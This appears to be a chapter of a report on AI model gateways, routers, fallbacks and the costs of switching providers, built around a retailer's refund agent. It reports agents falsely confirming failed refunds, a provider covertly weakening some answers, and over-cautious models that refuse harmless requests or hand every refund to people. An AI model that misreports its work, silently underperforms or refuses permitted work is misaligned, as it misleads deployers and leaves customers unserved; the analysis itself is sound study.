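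On 18 November 2025, a shared fault at Cloudflare gave many users of both ChatGPT and Claude error pages for around three hours, about 14 times the yearly figure of 13 minutes. Cloudflare traced it to a change in a database's permissions, which doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection software had to load. Deployers' requests don't always take the same route as traffic to consumer websites, so some fallbacks between OpenAI and Anthropic may have worked that day. But two AI companies can rely on the same network company without a deployer knowing it, and a deployer using Cloudflare's gateway could have lost the gateway as well.

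Some fallbacks share much more than a network with the model they replace. The first example in LiteLLM's documentation falls back from one OpenAI model to another, and Microsoft's Azure cloud hosts both. That fallback would help if one model were overloaded but not if Azure went down. Fallbacks can also spread outages. When a large provider fails, many customers' gateways send their requests to its rivals at once, and the rivals may reject some of them.

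These percentages measure only whether the retailer gets an answer. In Advani's tests, about one conversation in ten ended with a false claim of success, and these would all count as uptime.

### The gateway as a new dependency

The gateway can also fail. In August 2025 a database outage took OpenRouter's routing down for about 50 minutes. Even if that was its only failure of the year, it lasted almost four times as long as two independent providers would be down at the same time. The combined total of about an hour is still far less than the 44 hours with one provider, so a gateway can easily be worth having for uptime. But the retailer would be wise to keep a way of calling at least one provider directly.

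Security is a more serious concern. A gateway like LiteLLM uses a key for each provider, so a thief who broke into it could run up bills with all of them. The thief could also read shoppers' names and orders in the prompts, or alter the replies, which the harness would accept as usual. Fallbacks can leak data even without a break-in. In earlier releases of LiteLLM, a fallback could use a model that the caller wasn't permitted to use. If the retailer had barred a provider from handling its customers' data, LiteLLM might still have sent that provider the data during an outage at another. LiteLLM now checks the caller's permissions before each fallback unless the deployer turns the check off.

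Deployers that use OpenRouter also depend on its owner, Stripe. When OpenRouter agreed to join Stripe in August, it had about 90 staff and processed more than ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day for over 10 million developers and companies (OpenRouter, 2026). Stripe completed the purchase in November (Stripe Japan, *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了*, 2026). Neither company disclosed the price, but press reports range from over $7 billion to over $8 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal*, 2026).

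Stripe counts the vast majority of companies building with AI as customers, so it now does business with both the sellers and the buyers of models. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* describes OpenRouter as "a strategic control point" because it is where companies find, choose, use and pay for AI services. OpenRouter has promised that its neutrality "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company." If it breaks that promise, customers should be able to leave fairly easily, because its request format is very similar to OpenAI's, which other gateways also accept. A threat to drop the gateway may therefore be more believable than a threat to drop a model.

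OpenRouter could in principle punish the provider of a misbehaving model much more severely than the retailer can. If the retailer buys through OpenRouter and moves its refund desk to a rival, the provider's OpenRouter traffic may dip only slightly. If OpenRouter stopped offering the model, the provider would lose many customers at once. Even that might not hurt the largest providers much. Mills reported in August that the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all open-weight or open-source, and that none of Anthropic's were in the top ten. OpenRouter has also promised to offer users every model on an equal footing, which makes it an unlikely enforcer. And it can't see the retailer's payment records, so it would have trouble telling a false confirmation from a true one.

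## How routers choose a model

A fallback changes the model only after something has gone wrong. A router picks a model for every request, usually by weighing the expected quality of the answer against its price. For a request x, it chooses the model m with the highest value of

q_m(x) − λ × c_m(x).

Here q_m(x) is the predicted quality of model m's answer, such as its chance of being right, and c_m(x) is the predicted cost. The deployer sets λ, the amount of quality it would give up to save a cent.

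Suppose the retailer has a cheap model that costs 1 cent per request and an expensive one that costs 10 cents, and sets λ at 0.01. For a question about store opening hours, the cheap model has a 98 percent chance of answering well and the expensive model has a 99 percent chance. Their scores are 0.97 and 0.89, so the router picks the cheap model. For a disputed invoice, the chances are 60 and 85 percent and the scores are 0.59 and 0.75, so the router picks the expensive model. If the retailer tripled λ to 0.03, the invoice scores would be 0.57 and 0.55, and the router would pick the cheap model for the invoice too.

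In *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) proved that a rule of this form gives the highest predicted quality for any average budget. The only complication is that when two models score the same on some kind of request, the router may have to split those requests between them at random to spend exactly the budget. The proof takes the predictions as given, so a router with bad predictions can follow the rule perfectly and still choose badly.

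### Predicting quality

Cost is fairly easy to predict from the length of the request, the usual length of a model's answers and the price list. Quality is harder to predict. The most direct method is to run every candidate model on thousands of questions with known answers, record which models got each question right, and train a small program to predict the result from the question's text. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys many variations. A simple variation finds the past questions most similar to the new one and checks which models answered them correctly.

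RouteLLM, a router from 2024, was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and on comparisons judged by an AI model. It estimated the chance that an expensive model would answer a given request better than a cheap one, and sent the request to the expensive model if that chance was above a threshold.

A router can also learn from results. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a router on 2,919 coding tasks. The average score was 41.4 when it was given only the task, and 47.7 when it was also given statistics on how well each model did on each type of task. Perfect choices would have scored 57.0. The paper recommends that routers run the code the chosen model writes, check whether it works and record the result.

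FrugalGPT, from 2023, is an early example of a cascade. It sends each request to a cheap model first, and a scoring program estimates whether the answer is good enough. If it isn't, the cascade tries a more expensive model. The deployer doesn't have to guess in advance which questions are hard, but pays for two answers whenever the first one fails.

A cascade's performance depends on how accurately its scoring program judges answers. Kumar and Saminathan calculated that a cascade with perfect scoring would have succeeded in 92.7 percent of simulated customer-service conversations, against 81.0 percent for the best single model, while using about 1.6 models per conversation. No retailer has a perfect scoring program. One that read only the agent's reply would probably pass many false refund confirmations, since Advani's AI judges did badly at spotting them.

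### How much routers gain

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods using roughly 400,000 recorded answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. Of the 13 large models, GPT-5 had the highest average score on its own, at 66.0. The best router scored 68.6. A perfect router, which would pick a model that answered correctly whenever there was one, would have scored 85.7.

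The best router was very simple. It sorted questions into 64 groups by similarity and used each group's past results to choose a model. More elaborate methods gained little. In a separate test with 20 small models, four of the five routers scored between 70.3 and 71.9. Li and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from telling apart broad subjects such as mathematics and programming.

Several routers did worse than using GPT-5 for everything. FrugalGPT's method scored 59.7, though for less than half the cost. OpenRouter's automatic router scored 49.7, below the 53.5 from picking one of the 13 models at random. It chose from OpenRouter's own list of models as of December 2025, so the current version may do better. But that list included GPT-5, so the router could have matched GPT-5's score by choosing it every time.

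The baseline has a small unfair advantage because Li and colleagues identified GPT-5 as the best single model after seeing all the results. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found that this made no difference with the benchmark's full set of models. It matters more when a router receives kinds of requests that were missing from its training data.

Some of the gap to perfect routing may also be luck. If five equally good models each guess at a hard question, one of them will often be right, and a perfect router gets credit for choosing it. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) studied five copies of an image-and-text model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Chance could account for 0.096 of an apparent gap of 0.113. Models from different companies seem to differ more. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) collected ten answers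 to each question from each of nine models and counted a model as correct only if most of its answers were. A perfect router's score stayed close to the original 82.7 percent, while the best actual router scored 68.4 percent. But a router may not be able to close even a real gap. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that the question may not reveal which model will get it right.

Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) report better results in *LLMRouter*, where learned routers scored 14.6 percent higher than the strongest fixed model used for comparison. They explain that always using the largest model gave mediocre results in their tests. Routing has less to offer when one model is ahead on most tasks, as GPT-5 was in Li and colleagues' tests.

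Kumar and Saminathan tested four open-source routers on 290 tasks, including online shopping and customer service. Each router chose among a cheap, a mid-priced and an expensive model. In the tests with new model runs, the three models were GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The router chose once per task, or once per conversation in the customer-service test (tau2-bench), and could not switch models partway through. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

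| Method | RouterBench (questions) | BFCL (tool calls) | tau2-bench (customer service) | WebArena (websites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurelio router | 68.3 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 22.0 |
| vLLM router | 40.0 | 77.2 | 73.0 | 15.0 |
| LiteLLM router | 30.0 | 83.3 | 54.3 | 11.0 |
| RouteLLM | 30.0 | 83.3 | 54.3 | 11.0 |
| Always cheap | 30.0 | 83.3 | 54.3 | 11.0 |
| Always mid-priced | 68.3 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 22.0 |
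| Always expensive | 80.0 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| Best model for each task | 91.7 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 27.7 |

LiteLLM and RouteLLM chose the cheap model every time. Aurelio chose the mid-priced model almost every time, mostly because the requests didn't resemble its example phrases and it fell back on its default. Only the vLLM router varied its choice much, and Kumar and Saminathan found no clear sign that it did better than assigning the same mix of models at random. They used mostly default settings and wrote only three example phrases per price level for Aurelio, so a deployer that tuned its router could do better. But a deployer that keeps the default settings may be sending nearly all its work to one model.

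### A good router can make a model harder to drop

Suppose model A solves 80 of a firm's 100 tasks, model B solves 78, and perfect routing between them solves 90. Then both models solve the same 68 tasks, only A solves another 12, only B solves another 10, and neither solves the remaining 10.

A firm that uses only model A and replaces it with model B loses 12 tasks but gains 10, a net loss of 2. A firm with a perfect router already solves those 10 tasks using B, so if it drops A, it loses 12 and gains none. Both firms end up solving 78 tasks, but the firm with the router loses six times as many by dropping A.

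This raises g, the monthly value lost by moving to the substitute, in the inequality for when switching pays. If each task is worth $1,000 a month, g is $12,000 for the firm with the router and $2,000 for the other. The firm with the router should have a lower switching cost, because B is already connected and doing some of the work. But it saves that money only once, and it loses the extra $10,000 every month. Over a year, the extra loss of $120,000 would outweigh a $100,000 saving on switching.

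The firm with the router may also have less business to withdraw from A. If B is cheaper, the router needs A for only 12 of the 100 tasks, while the firm that relies on A sends it all 100. Dropping A would then hurt the firm with the router more than it would hurt the firm that relies on A, and A's provider would lose less business.

Real routers are far from perfect, which makes the effect smaller. If the firm's router solved 82 tasks, it would solve 4 fewer without A. The customer-service test shows a pattern similar to the example's. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 completed 81.0 and 79.7 percent of the tasks, while perfect routing among all three models would have completed 91.0 percent. For a firm that uses only one model, the two Claude models look like close substitutes, but they could become harder to replace as routers improve. A router's high score may mean that each model can do tasks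 the others can't, so it is poor evidence that a firm could drop any one of them.

### Putting misbehaviour into the formula

The standard formula has no term for misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues' general version, which covers many kinds of router, is also performance minus λ times cost. *RACER* (2026) describes a "risk-aware" router, but the risk is picking a model that can't answer the question correctly.

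Suppose a benchmark counts only completed refunds. When a refund fails, a model scores zero whether it admits the failure or claims the refund went through. A model that completes 82 percent of refunds and lies about the rest would score higher than one that completes 80 percent and is honest about every failure.

A deployer could count honesty as part of quality, since Dekoninck and colleagues allow q to measure any kind of performance. It is clearer to add a separate penalty:

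q_m(x) − λ × c_m(x) − μ × r_m(x).

Here r_m(x) is the estimated chance that the model causes a confirmed incident, and μ is how bad an incident is compared with an ordinary failure. The deployer could also use a block list, which removes a model altogether once its incident rate passes a limit.

Suppose the incumbent handles 90 percent of refund requests well and the substitute 85 percent, at the same price. The incumbent sends 2 false confirmations per thousand requests and the substitute 0.5. The retailer decides that a false confirmation is as bad as 40 ordinary failures, so μ is 40. Leaving out the equal costs, the incumbent scores 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82 and the substitute 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83, so the router should send refund requests to the substitute.

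But the retailer has to estimate these rates from incidents. If the incumbent handles 500 refund requests a week, it will have no incidents in about 37 percent of weeks. After such a week, a router that used only the latest audit would estimate the incumbent's incident rate as zero, raise its score to 0.90 and send it the refunds. After a week with two incidents, the incumbent's score would be 0.74. The router would keep switching models because of chance variation in the number of incidents.

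A block list has the same problem. If the limit is one false confirmation per thousand requests, a single incident in a week of 500 requests exceeds it. A model that handled all the refunds and made false confirmations at half the permitted rate would still have a 22 percent chance of being blocked in any given week, and a 63 percent chance within four weeks.

If the retailer waited for 10,000 requests and blocked any model with more than 10 incidents, it would wrongly block the better model or keep the worse one only about 1 percent of the time. At 500 requests a week, this would take 20 weeks, during which the worse model would send about 20 false confirmations.

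It takes even longer to collect data on the substitute. If it handles 5 percent of the refunds, the retailer checks only 25 of its cases a week. As a rule of thumb, when n checks find no incidents, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. The retailer would need 3,000 clean checks to be fairly confident that the substitute's rate was below one in a thousand, which would take 120 weeks. The comparison may also be unfair if the router gives the two models different kinds of requests. Moslem and Kelleher describe statistical methods that correct for this bias when training a router.

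The retailer can test for false confirmations because it knows they happen when a refund fails. It could connect each model to a fake payment system and make 40 refunds fail. If the two models differed as much as the best and worst in Advani's data, the retailer would see about 5 false claims from one and 32 from the other, enough to tell them apart in an afternoon. This test doesn't work for misbehaviour whose trigger nobody has thought of.

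Bhatti and Vaddina studied routers designed to minimise harm. Their main test used 393 dangerous requests and 44 models, and measured whether the models complied, not whether they deceived their deployers. On categories of request that the router had not seen in training, 8.2 percent of answers were harmful with the router, compared with 11.3 percent with the best single model. The gain was smaller with smaller sets of models. In 82 to 91 percent of cases, one version of the router sent every test request to the same model that would have been chosen by a simple average. A retailer might get most of the benefit by using the model that behaves best on refunds for all of them.

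The safest model can also be unhelpful. The model with the lowest rate of harm in that study refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. Likewise, a support agent that passed every refund to a human would never send a false confirmation. The retailer's router may favour such an agent if μ is set too high.

### Several models behind one name

Finding out which model wrote a bad reply is harder when the provider does its own routing. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, launched with a router that chose between models out of users' view.

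A more recent example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic restored on 1 July 2026 after a three-week suspension. New safeguards passed some cybersecurity requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Some routine coding tasks went to Opus 4.8 too. Requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8, and many biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, whose rules also cover Fable 5.1. The safety checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can cause a switch.

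When Claude's apps switch models, users see a notice and a label with the name of the model that answered. Companies that use the API receive a refusal unless they have turned switching on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that each API response includes the name of the model that produced it. A deployer can therefore usually find out which model misbehaved if it keeps the right records, though it is easy to make mistakes in doing so.

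After a switch from Fable to Opus, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to Opus for about an hour. Replies to those requests don't contain the usual switch marker, because Fable never refused the requests. A deployer that searched its logs only for the marker would attribute these replies to Fable, so it needs to record the model named in every reply.

Two models can also produce a single reply. When a deployer receives text as the model produces it, the safety check may stop Fable partway through, and Opus then continues from the unfinished text. The response names Fable at the start and Opus only later. If Fable began a sentence falsely saying that a refund had gone through and Opus finished it, it would be hard to say which model was responsible for the false claim.

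Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic deliberately weakened some of the model's answers on advanced AI development, and that this was "not visible to the user." Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. Among the tasks that cause a visible switch, its current help page lists a narrow set of AI development tasks. A company that received a weakened answer might reasonably have concluded that Fable was sabotaging its work. Because Anthropic had chosen the restriction, threatening to replace the model could only have helped by influencing Anthropic.

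A deployer that is wrong about which model answered may also choose the wrong substitute. If Opus 4.8 wrote the bad replies but the deployer blamed Fable, the deployer might move the whole task to Opus 4.8 and make the problem worse. Anthropic's built-in switching offers little protection against this, because Anthropic decides which models a deployer may name as fallbacks. The deployer needs a gateway or its own code to send refused requests to a rival's model.

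## What still ties a deployer to one model

Most large companies already have a rival's model to send work to. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed executives at 100 large companies for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and found that 81 percent used three or more model families, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. Yet Costa (2026), in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, concludes that companies add providers but rarely replace one with another. Costa compares the a16z result with another survey, in which only 11 percent of teams had changed provider in the past year and 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider.

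Both figures are less reliable than they look. The 81 percent counts models "in testing or production", so it includes a company that relies on one model and is testing two others. The respondents weren't a random sample, and a16z has invested in OpenAI. The 11 percent comes from Menlo Ventures (2025), which surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at startups and large companies in June and July, so it represents about 16 people. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Its figure probably also leaves out companies that moved a task to a rival and kept both contracts.

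In the Menlo survey, 77 percent of teams changed models within a year, counting upgrades. Most teams could evidently test and deploy a new model, so they stayed with the same provider for other reasons, of which there are many possibilities.

### Prompts written for one model

When the model behind a refund agent does something wrong, somebody usually adds a sentence to the prompt telling it not to. After two years, many of these sentences correct the habits of that particular model, and nobody remembers which ones do. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that applications built around a model's quirks may be costly to "transplant".

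In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well prompts tuned for one model work on others. They used a program to tune a prompt for each of 11 models on the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. Then they tested each model on 400 questions using the prompts tuned for the other models. On average, these prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4 percent compared with the model's original, untuned prompt, and 90.4 percent of the answers stayed the same.

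A deployer considering a switch needs to know how much worse its old prompt performs on the new model than a prompt tuned for that model. The 1.4 percent loss sounds small, but it does not measure that gap. The result suggests that most of the benefit of tuning is lost in the switch.

Results from chess are more mixed. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eight models and then swapped them between models. Of 49 swaps, 31 raised the new model's score on 559 test puzzles, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a weak model, helped all seven others, by 0.18 to 3.10 percentage points. With it, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.6 percent, higher than with the prompts tuned for DeepSeek itself. But the prompt tuned for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the model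 that gained the most from tuning, lowered the scores of five of the seven others.

Software can also rewrite a prompt for a new model, though it may delete the wrong parts. In *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025) moved tuned prompts from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, both now old models. On questions about a table of penguins, the old prompt scored 95.8 percent with the new model. After 15 rounds of automatic rewriting based only on mistakes, the score was 92.3 percent, which Davari and colleagues blame on lost instructions. When the program also used correct answers to identify which instructions to keep, the score reached 98.0 percent. This took about 2,800 calls to AI models, which cost far less than an engineer's time.

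The most useful evidence comes from *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers questions in 5.3 million chats a month. Verint rejected two open-weight OpenAI models because they couldn't reliably produce the format its software reads. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had the same problem until Verint added examples of the right format to the prompt. For Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, another candidate, neither hand-written nor automatic changes clearly improved on the old prompt. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work, and it answered more questions correctly than Haiku at a lower price.

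Replacing Claude 3 Haiku was a fairly easy case, because it dates from early 2024 and most of the candidates were newer. A company that drops one of the best current models won't have that advantage. Even so, Casey and colleagues were surprised by how well a prompt optimised for Haiku worked with other models. Prompts that companies shorten to save money may be harder to move. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, cut the worked examples in a prompt by about 65 percent without changing a model's answers, but a prompt shortened for one model didn't always work for another.

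All of these tests require one short answer at a time, but a long-running agent may take a hundred steps, and small losses add up. If an agent gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a hundred-step task 61 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, that falls to 37 percent. Agents do recover from many mistakes, so the real loss is probably smaller, but a 1.4 percent change on single questions is a poor guide to its size. When Lesort and colleagues tried the tuned prompts in actual play, for up to ten moves against a strong chess program, they found no clear improvement even without a change of model.

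### The rest of the harness

The same model can do much better in one harness than in another. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested agents on long office-style tasks in several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3 percent in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, but 69.8 percent in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, scored between 78.1 and 79.0 percent in all four harnesses. A company that tried both models in Codex would probably judge GLM-5.1 the better substitute, even though Opus 4.8 scored lower mainly because it didn't suit that harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a similar gap on 50 programming tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.5 solved six in one harness and one in another.

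Other studies seem to show the opposite, that a harness tuned for one model can also improve results with others. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) used software to improve a coding harness for GPT-5.4, then tested the harness with five alternatives, some of them the same model at other reasoning settings. Scores rose for all five, by 2.3 to 10.1 percentage points. *MemoHarness* (2026) tuned a harness with GPT-5.3-Codex and found gains of 3.8 to 23.3 points with six other models. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0 to 73.8 percent.

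The different baselines help reconcile these results. The gains are measured against a basic harness, so they show that a harness tuned for one model works better on a new model than an untuned harness does, but not that it works as well as one tuned for the new model. *ExpHarness* (2026) made that second comparison and found that a transferred harness generally did worse than one trained for the new model.

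Suppose the retailer's substitute model would handle 80 percent of refund requests well in a basic harness, 85 percent in the incumbent's harness and 88 percent in a harness built for it. Keeping the incumbent's harness would be better than using a basic one, but the result would be 3 percentage points lower than with the custom harness. The retailer can accept that shortfall every month or pay engineers once to build the custom harness.

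Some models may be easier to move to than others. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its own model, describes tests in six families of harness and concludes that the model doesn't depend closely on any of them. DeepSeek has an interest in that conclusion, but a company that hopes to win customers from its rivals also has good reason to make its model work in their harnesses.

### Cached text, memory and fine-tuned versions

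Providers can store the start of a prompt instead of reprocessing it at every step. They charge much less for stored text, often about a tenth of the normal price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens each. At that price, a coding agent's 200,000 tokens of files and notes would cost about 10 cents to reread on the model it already uses, and $1 to process in the first step after switching to the other.

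That charge of roughly a dollar per conversation is unlikely to keep a company from leaving for good. With 1,000 conversations open on the day of the move, the company would pay about $900 extra. The charge matters more if the company uses a router that keeps moving a long conversation between models, because it may have to pay the full price repeatedly.

Stored memory is a longer-lasting tie. Many agents write notes about customers and past work, and a replacement model has to be able to use them. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tested this with a Llama model and a Qwen model on an artificial task. Qwen's accuracy was 13.3 percentage points lower with Llama's free-form notes than with its own, while Llama's was 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes. When both models had to fill in the same fixed fields, swapping the memory changed accuracy by at most about 0.1 points.

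A retailer that uses an AI agent to handle refunds can make switching models easier by storing the order number, the amount and the date of any promise in a database, and by keeping the agent's own summaries to a minimum. The retailer should also run the database itself, because if the provider runs the memory as part of its service, the retailer may have to extract the notes before it can convert them for another model.

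Fine-tuning, which means further training of a model on a company's own examples, creates a stronger tie. A company that fine-tunes a closed model usually can't take the result to another vendor. It can train another model on the same examples, but it has to pay for the training and test everything again. Some customisation, such as "soft prompts" (strings of numbers learned for one model), has to be converted before it works with another model. *Don't Start Over* (2026) trains a small adapter to translate soft prompts between models.

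Training can tie a model to a harness too. In *CoTrace* (2026), one trained version of a model solved 24.7 percent of a set of programming problems in a standard harness and 35.0 percent in a harness developed alongside it. Wang and colleagues report that large companies have moved from fine-tuning towards better prompts and routing, so fewer of them may face these problems now.

### Tests, approvals and habits

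A company could ask the new model whether it will follow the rules, but the answer poorly predicts its behavior. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open-weight models the same role description, memories and rules, and tested them in workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields, with pressure from, for example, an impatient manager. Every model answered that it would comply, but their decisions differed significantly in two of the three pairings. The role description and memories made one model much more compliant and had little effect on the other two.

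The retailer therefore has to test what the substitute does, and good tests take people's time. At Verint, three people graded 146 answers together, agreeing on rules for the awkward cases as they went. They used these grades to check five automatic graders. On Verint's own questions, even the best one accepted an estimated 37.5 percent of the wrong answers. A company can reuse its graded examples for every later candidate, so testing ties a deployer to its current model mostly when it hasn't built any tests yet.

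A new provider also has to pass security, privacy and legal reviews. Costa points out that each one brings its own documents, certificates and data-processing agreement. Verint's internal review ruled out many models before anyone tested them, because of licensing, bias or rules on where data may be stored. In more sensitive settings, such as the Pentagon, changing models can mean recertifying the whole system.

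The effect of staff habits is harder to estimate. The people who check the retailer's refunds have learned where the current model tends to make mistakes, and they look there first. Even a replacement that makes fewer mistakes may make them where staff aren't checking. There seems to be little research on how long staff take to adjust, so any figure is a guess.

### Contracts and bundles

A company that has committed to spending a certain amount with a provider loses whatever it hasn't used when it leaves. This tie weakens as the contract runs out, so a company that is stuck at the start of its contract may be free to leave near the end.

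Cloud companies often sell several makers' models under one contract, so a deployer might be able to move from Claude to a Qwen model and keep its discount, security approval and billing arrangement. The deployer would then be tied to the cloud company rather than to one model, which makes it harder to leave the cloud but easier to replace a misbehaving model.

Switching is harder when the model comes bundled with other software. In the a16z survey, 65 percent of companies preferred AI products from their established suppliers when these were available, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. Taboga argues that advantages like these protect the large American AI companies even when a comparable open-weight model is free to download. A retailer whose refund agent came as part of its customer-service software may not be able to choose the model at all.

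Cheap offers can make it easier to add providers but no easier to drop one. In August 2025 the US government arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency and Gemini for 47 cents. At those prices an agency has almost no reason to end a deal, even if it stops using that model for most of its work.

### A better model

The strongest tie may be that no other model is as good. A company can overcome the other ties with a one-time project, but if it switches to a worse model, it will get worse results until a rival catches up.

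Menlo found that companies mostly chose models for performance, often ignored cheaper ones, and moved quickly when a better one appeared. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45 percent of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude Sonnet 4, and the share using Sonnet 3.5 had dropped from 83 to 16 percent. But in an earlier Menlo survey, which Willison (2024) quotes, companies that changed models cited security and safety most often (46 percent), just ahead of price (44 percent) and performance (42 percent). "Security and safety" could easily mean data protection, so the survey isn't good evidence that companies drop models for deceiving them.

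The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied usage on OpenRouter in 2025. Changing models there takes a one-line edit, yet closed models accounted for about 80 percent of the tokens despite costing roughly six times as much as open ones. The difficulty of connecting to another provider can't explain the closed models' share. Users may have thought the closed models were worth the money, distrusted the open ones, or never got round to comparing them.

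That pattern had ended by August 2026, when the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all open-weight or open-source. This doesn't prove that many customers switched. The market was growing so fast that new customers and new kinds of work could have changed the shares even if every existing customer had kept using the same models. He and colleagues report that OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026.

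Lindy, a startup that sells AI assistants, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which suggests that even complicated agents can be moved. But model fees are probably one of the largest costs for such a company, and working with models is its main business. It can also spread the cost of a migration over far more requests than a retailer with one refund desk can.

List prices can exaggerate what a company would save by switching. Taboga notes that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model released in July 2026, cost 30 percent as much per token as Claude Fable 5. But because Kimi K3 wrote at great length, running the same tests cost 43 percent as much. It also produced text at less than half the speed. Even a good enough substitute may lack the capacity to take new customers. After Kimi K3's release, its maker temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it couldn't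 serve them all.

### What the retailer would pay

The retailer's switching cost was $400,000 without preparation and $100,000 with a gateway and a set of tests. The table breaks these totals into plausible parts, assuming that a day of skilled work costs about $1,000. In the last column, the retailer has also reviewed the substitute in advance, regularly runs some refunds on it, stores its memory in fixed fields and has a contract that lets it spend its commitment on other models. All the figures are invented, and those in the table are in thousands of dollars.

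| Cost of moving the refund desk | No preparation | Gateway and tests | Further preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the new model to the harness, tools and logs | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Building and running tests, grading answers | 170 | 10 | 10 |
| Adapting the prompts and harness | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Converting stored memory | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Retraining a small fine-tuned model that sorts complaints | 10 | 10 | 10 |
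| Security and legal review | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Running both models side by side | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Training staff | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Unused spending commitment | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **400** | **100** | **50** |

Testing is the largest item for the unprepared retailer, which has to build a fake payment system, collect past conversations and have people grade them before it can tell whether the substitute is any good. A gateway doesn't reduce this work. It mostly removes the cost in the first row, which may be why demonstrations of switching look so easy.

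Cutting the retailer's switching cost from $100,000 to $50,000 can change its decision. Leaving would save $90,000 over three months, before the cost of switching. A believable promise of a fix within that time was therefore enough to keep the retailer when switching cost $100,000, but it isn't at $50,000. The retailer has already paid for the reviews and rehearsals, but staying wouldn't recover that money.

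### Making it cheaper to leave

Regression tests, which rerun the same cases after every change, reduce several of these costs. Engineers can see within minutes whether a new prompt has broken something, so they spend fewer days adapting the prompt and can run a shorter side-by-side trial. The retailer also needs these tests whenever its provider releases an upgrade, so it can justify much of the expense even if it never expects to carry out a threat to leave.

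A rehearsed switch catches problems that the tests miss. The retailer could run all its refunds on the substitute for one day each quarter, with people checking the payments. It might discover that the substitute's account has a low limit on requests per minute, or that a report somebody needs works only with the incumbent's logs. Finding these problems in a rehearsal, when they are easy to fix, is much less annoying than finding them during a real switch.

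The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and its main rivals later adopted, is a common way to connect agents to tools. If the retailer builds its order lookup as an MCP service, any harness that supports the protocol can use it, which saves work in the first row of the table. The retailer still has to test whether a new model looks up orders when it should and responds well when a lookup fails, because MCP doesn't improve either.

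The timing of a switch can help a customer as much as technology can. Casey and colleagues write that providers retire the models Verint uses roughly every 12 months. When a model is retired, the retailer has to adapt its prompts, run its tests, retrain its complaint sorter and hold a trial even if it stays with the same provider. This work costs $55,000 in the middle column of the table. Leaving for a rival at that point would cost only about $45,000 more than staying, so a provider should take a threat to leave most seriously just before it retires a model.

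Laws on leaving a supplier reduce some of the remaining obstacles. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers of cloud services leave with at most two months' notice and take their data with them. From 12 January 2027 it also bans switching fees. The Act probably covers many rented models. However, it still allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, and it is unlikely to require a provider to hand over a fine-tuned version of a closed model.

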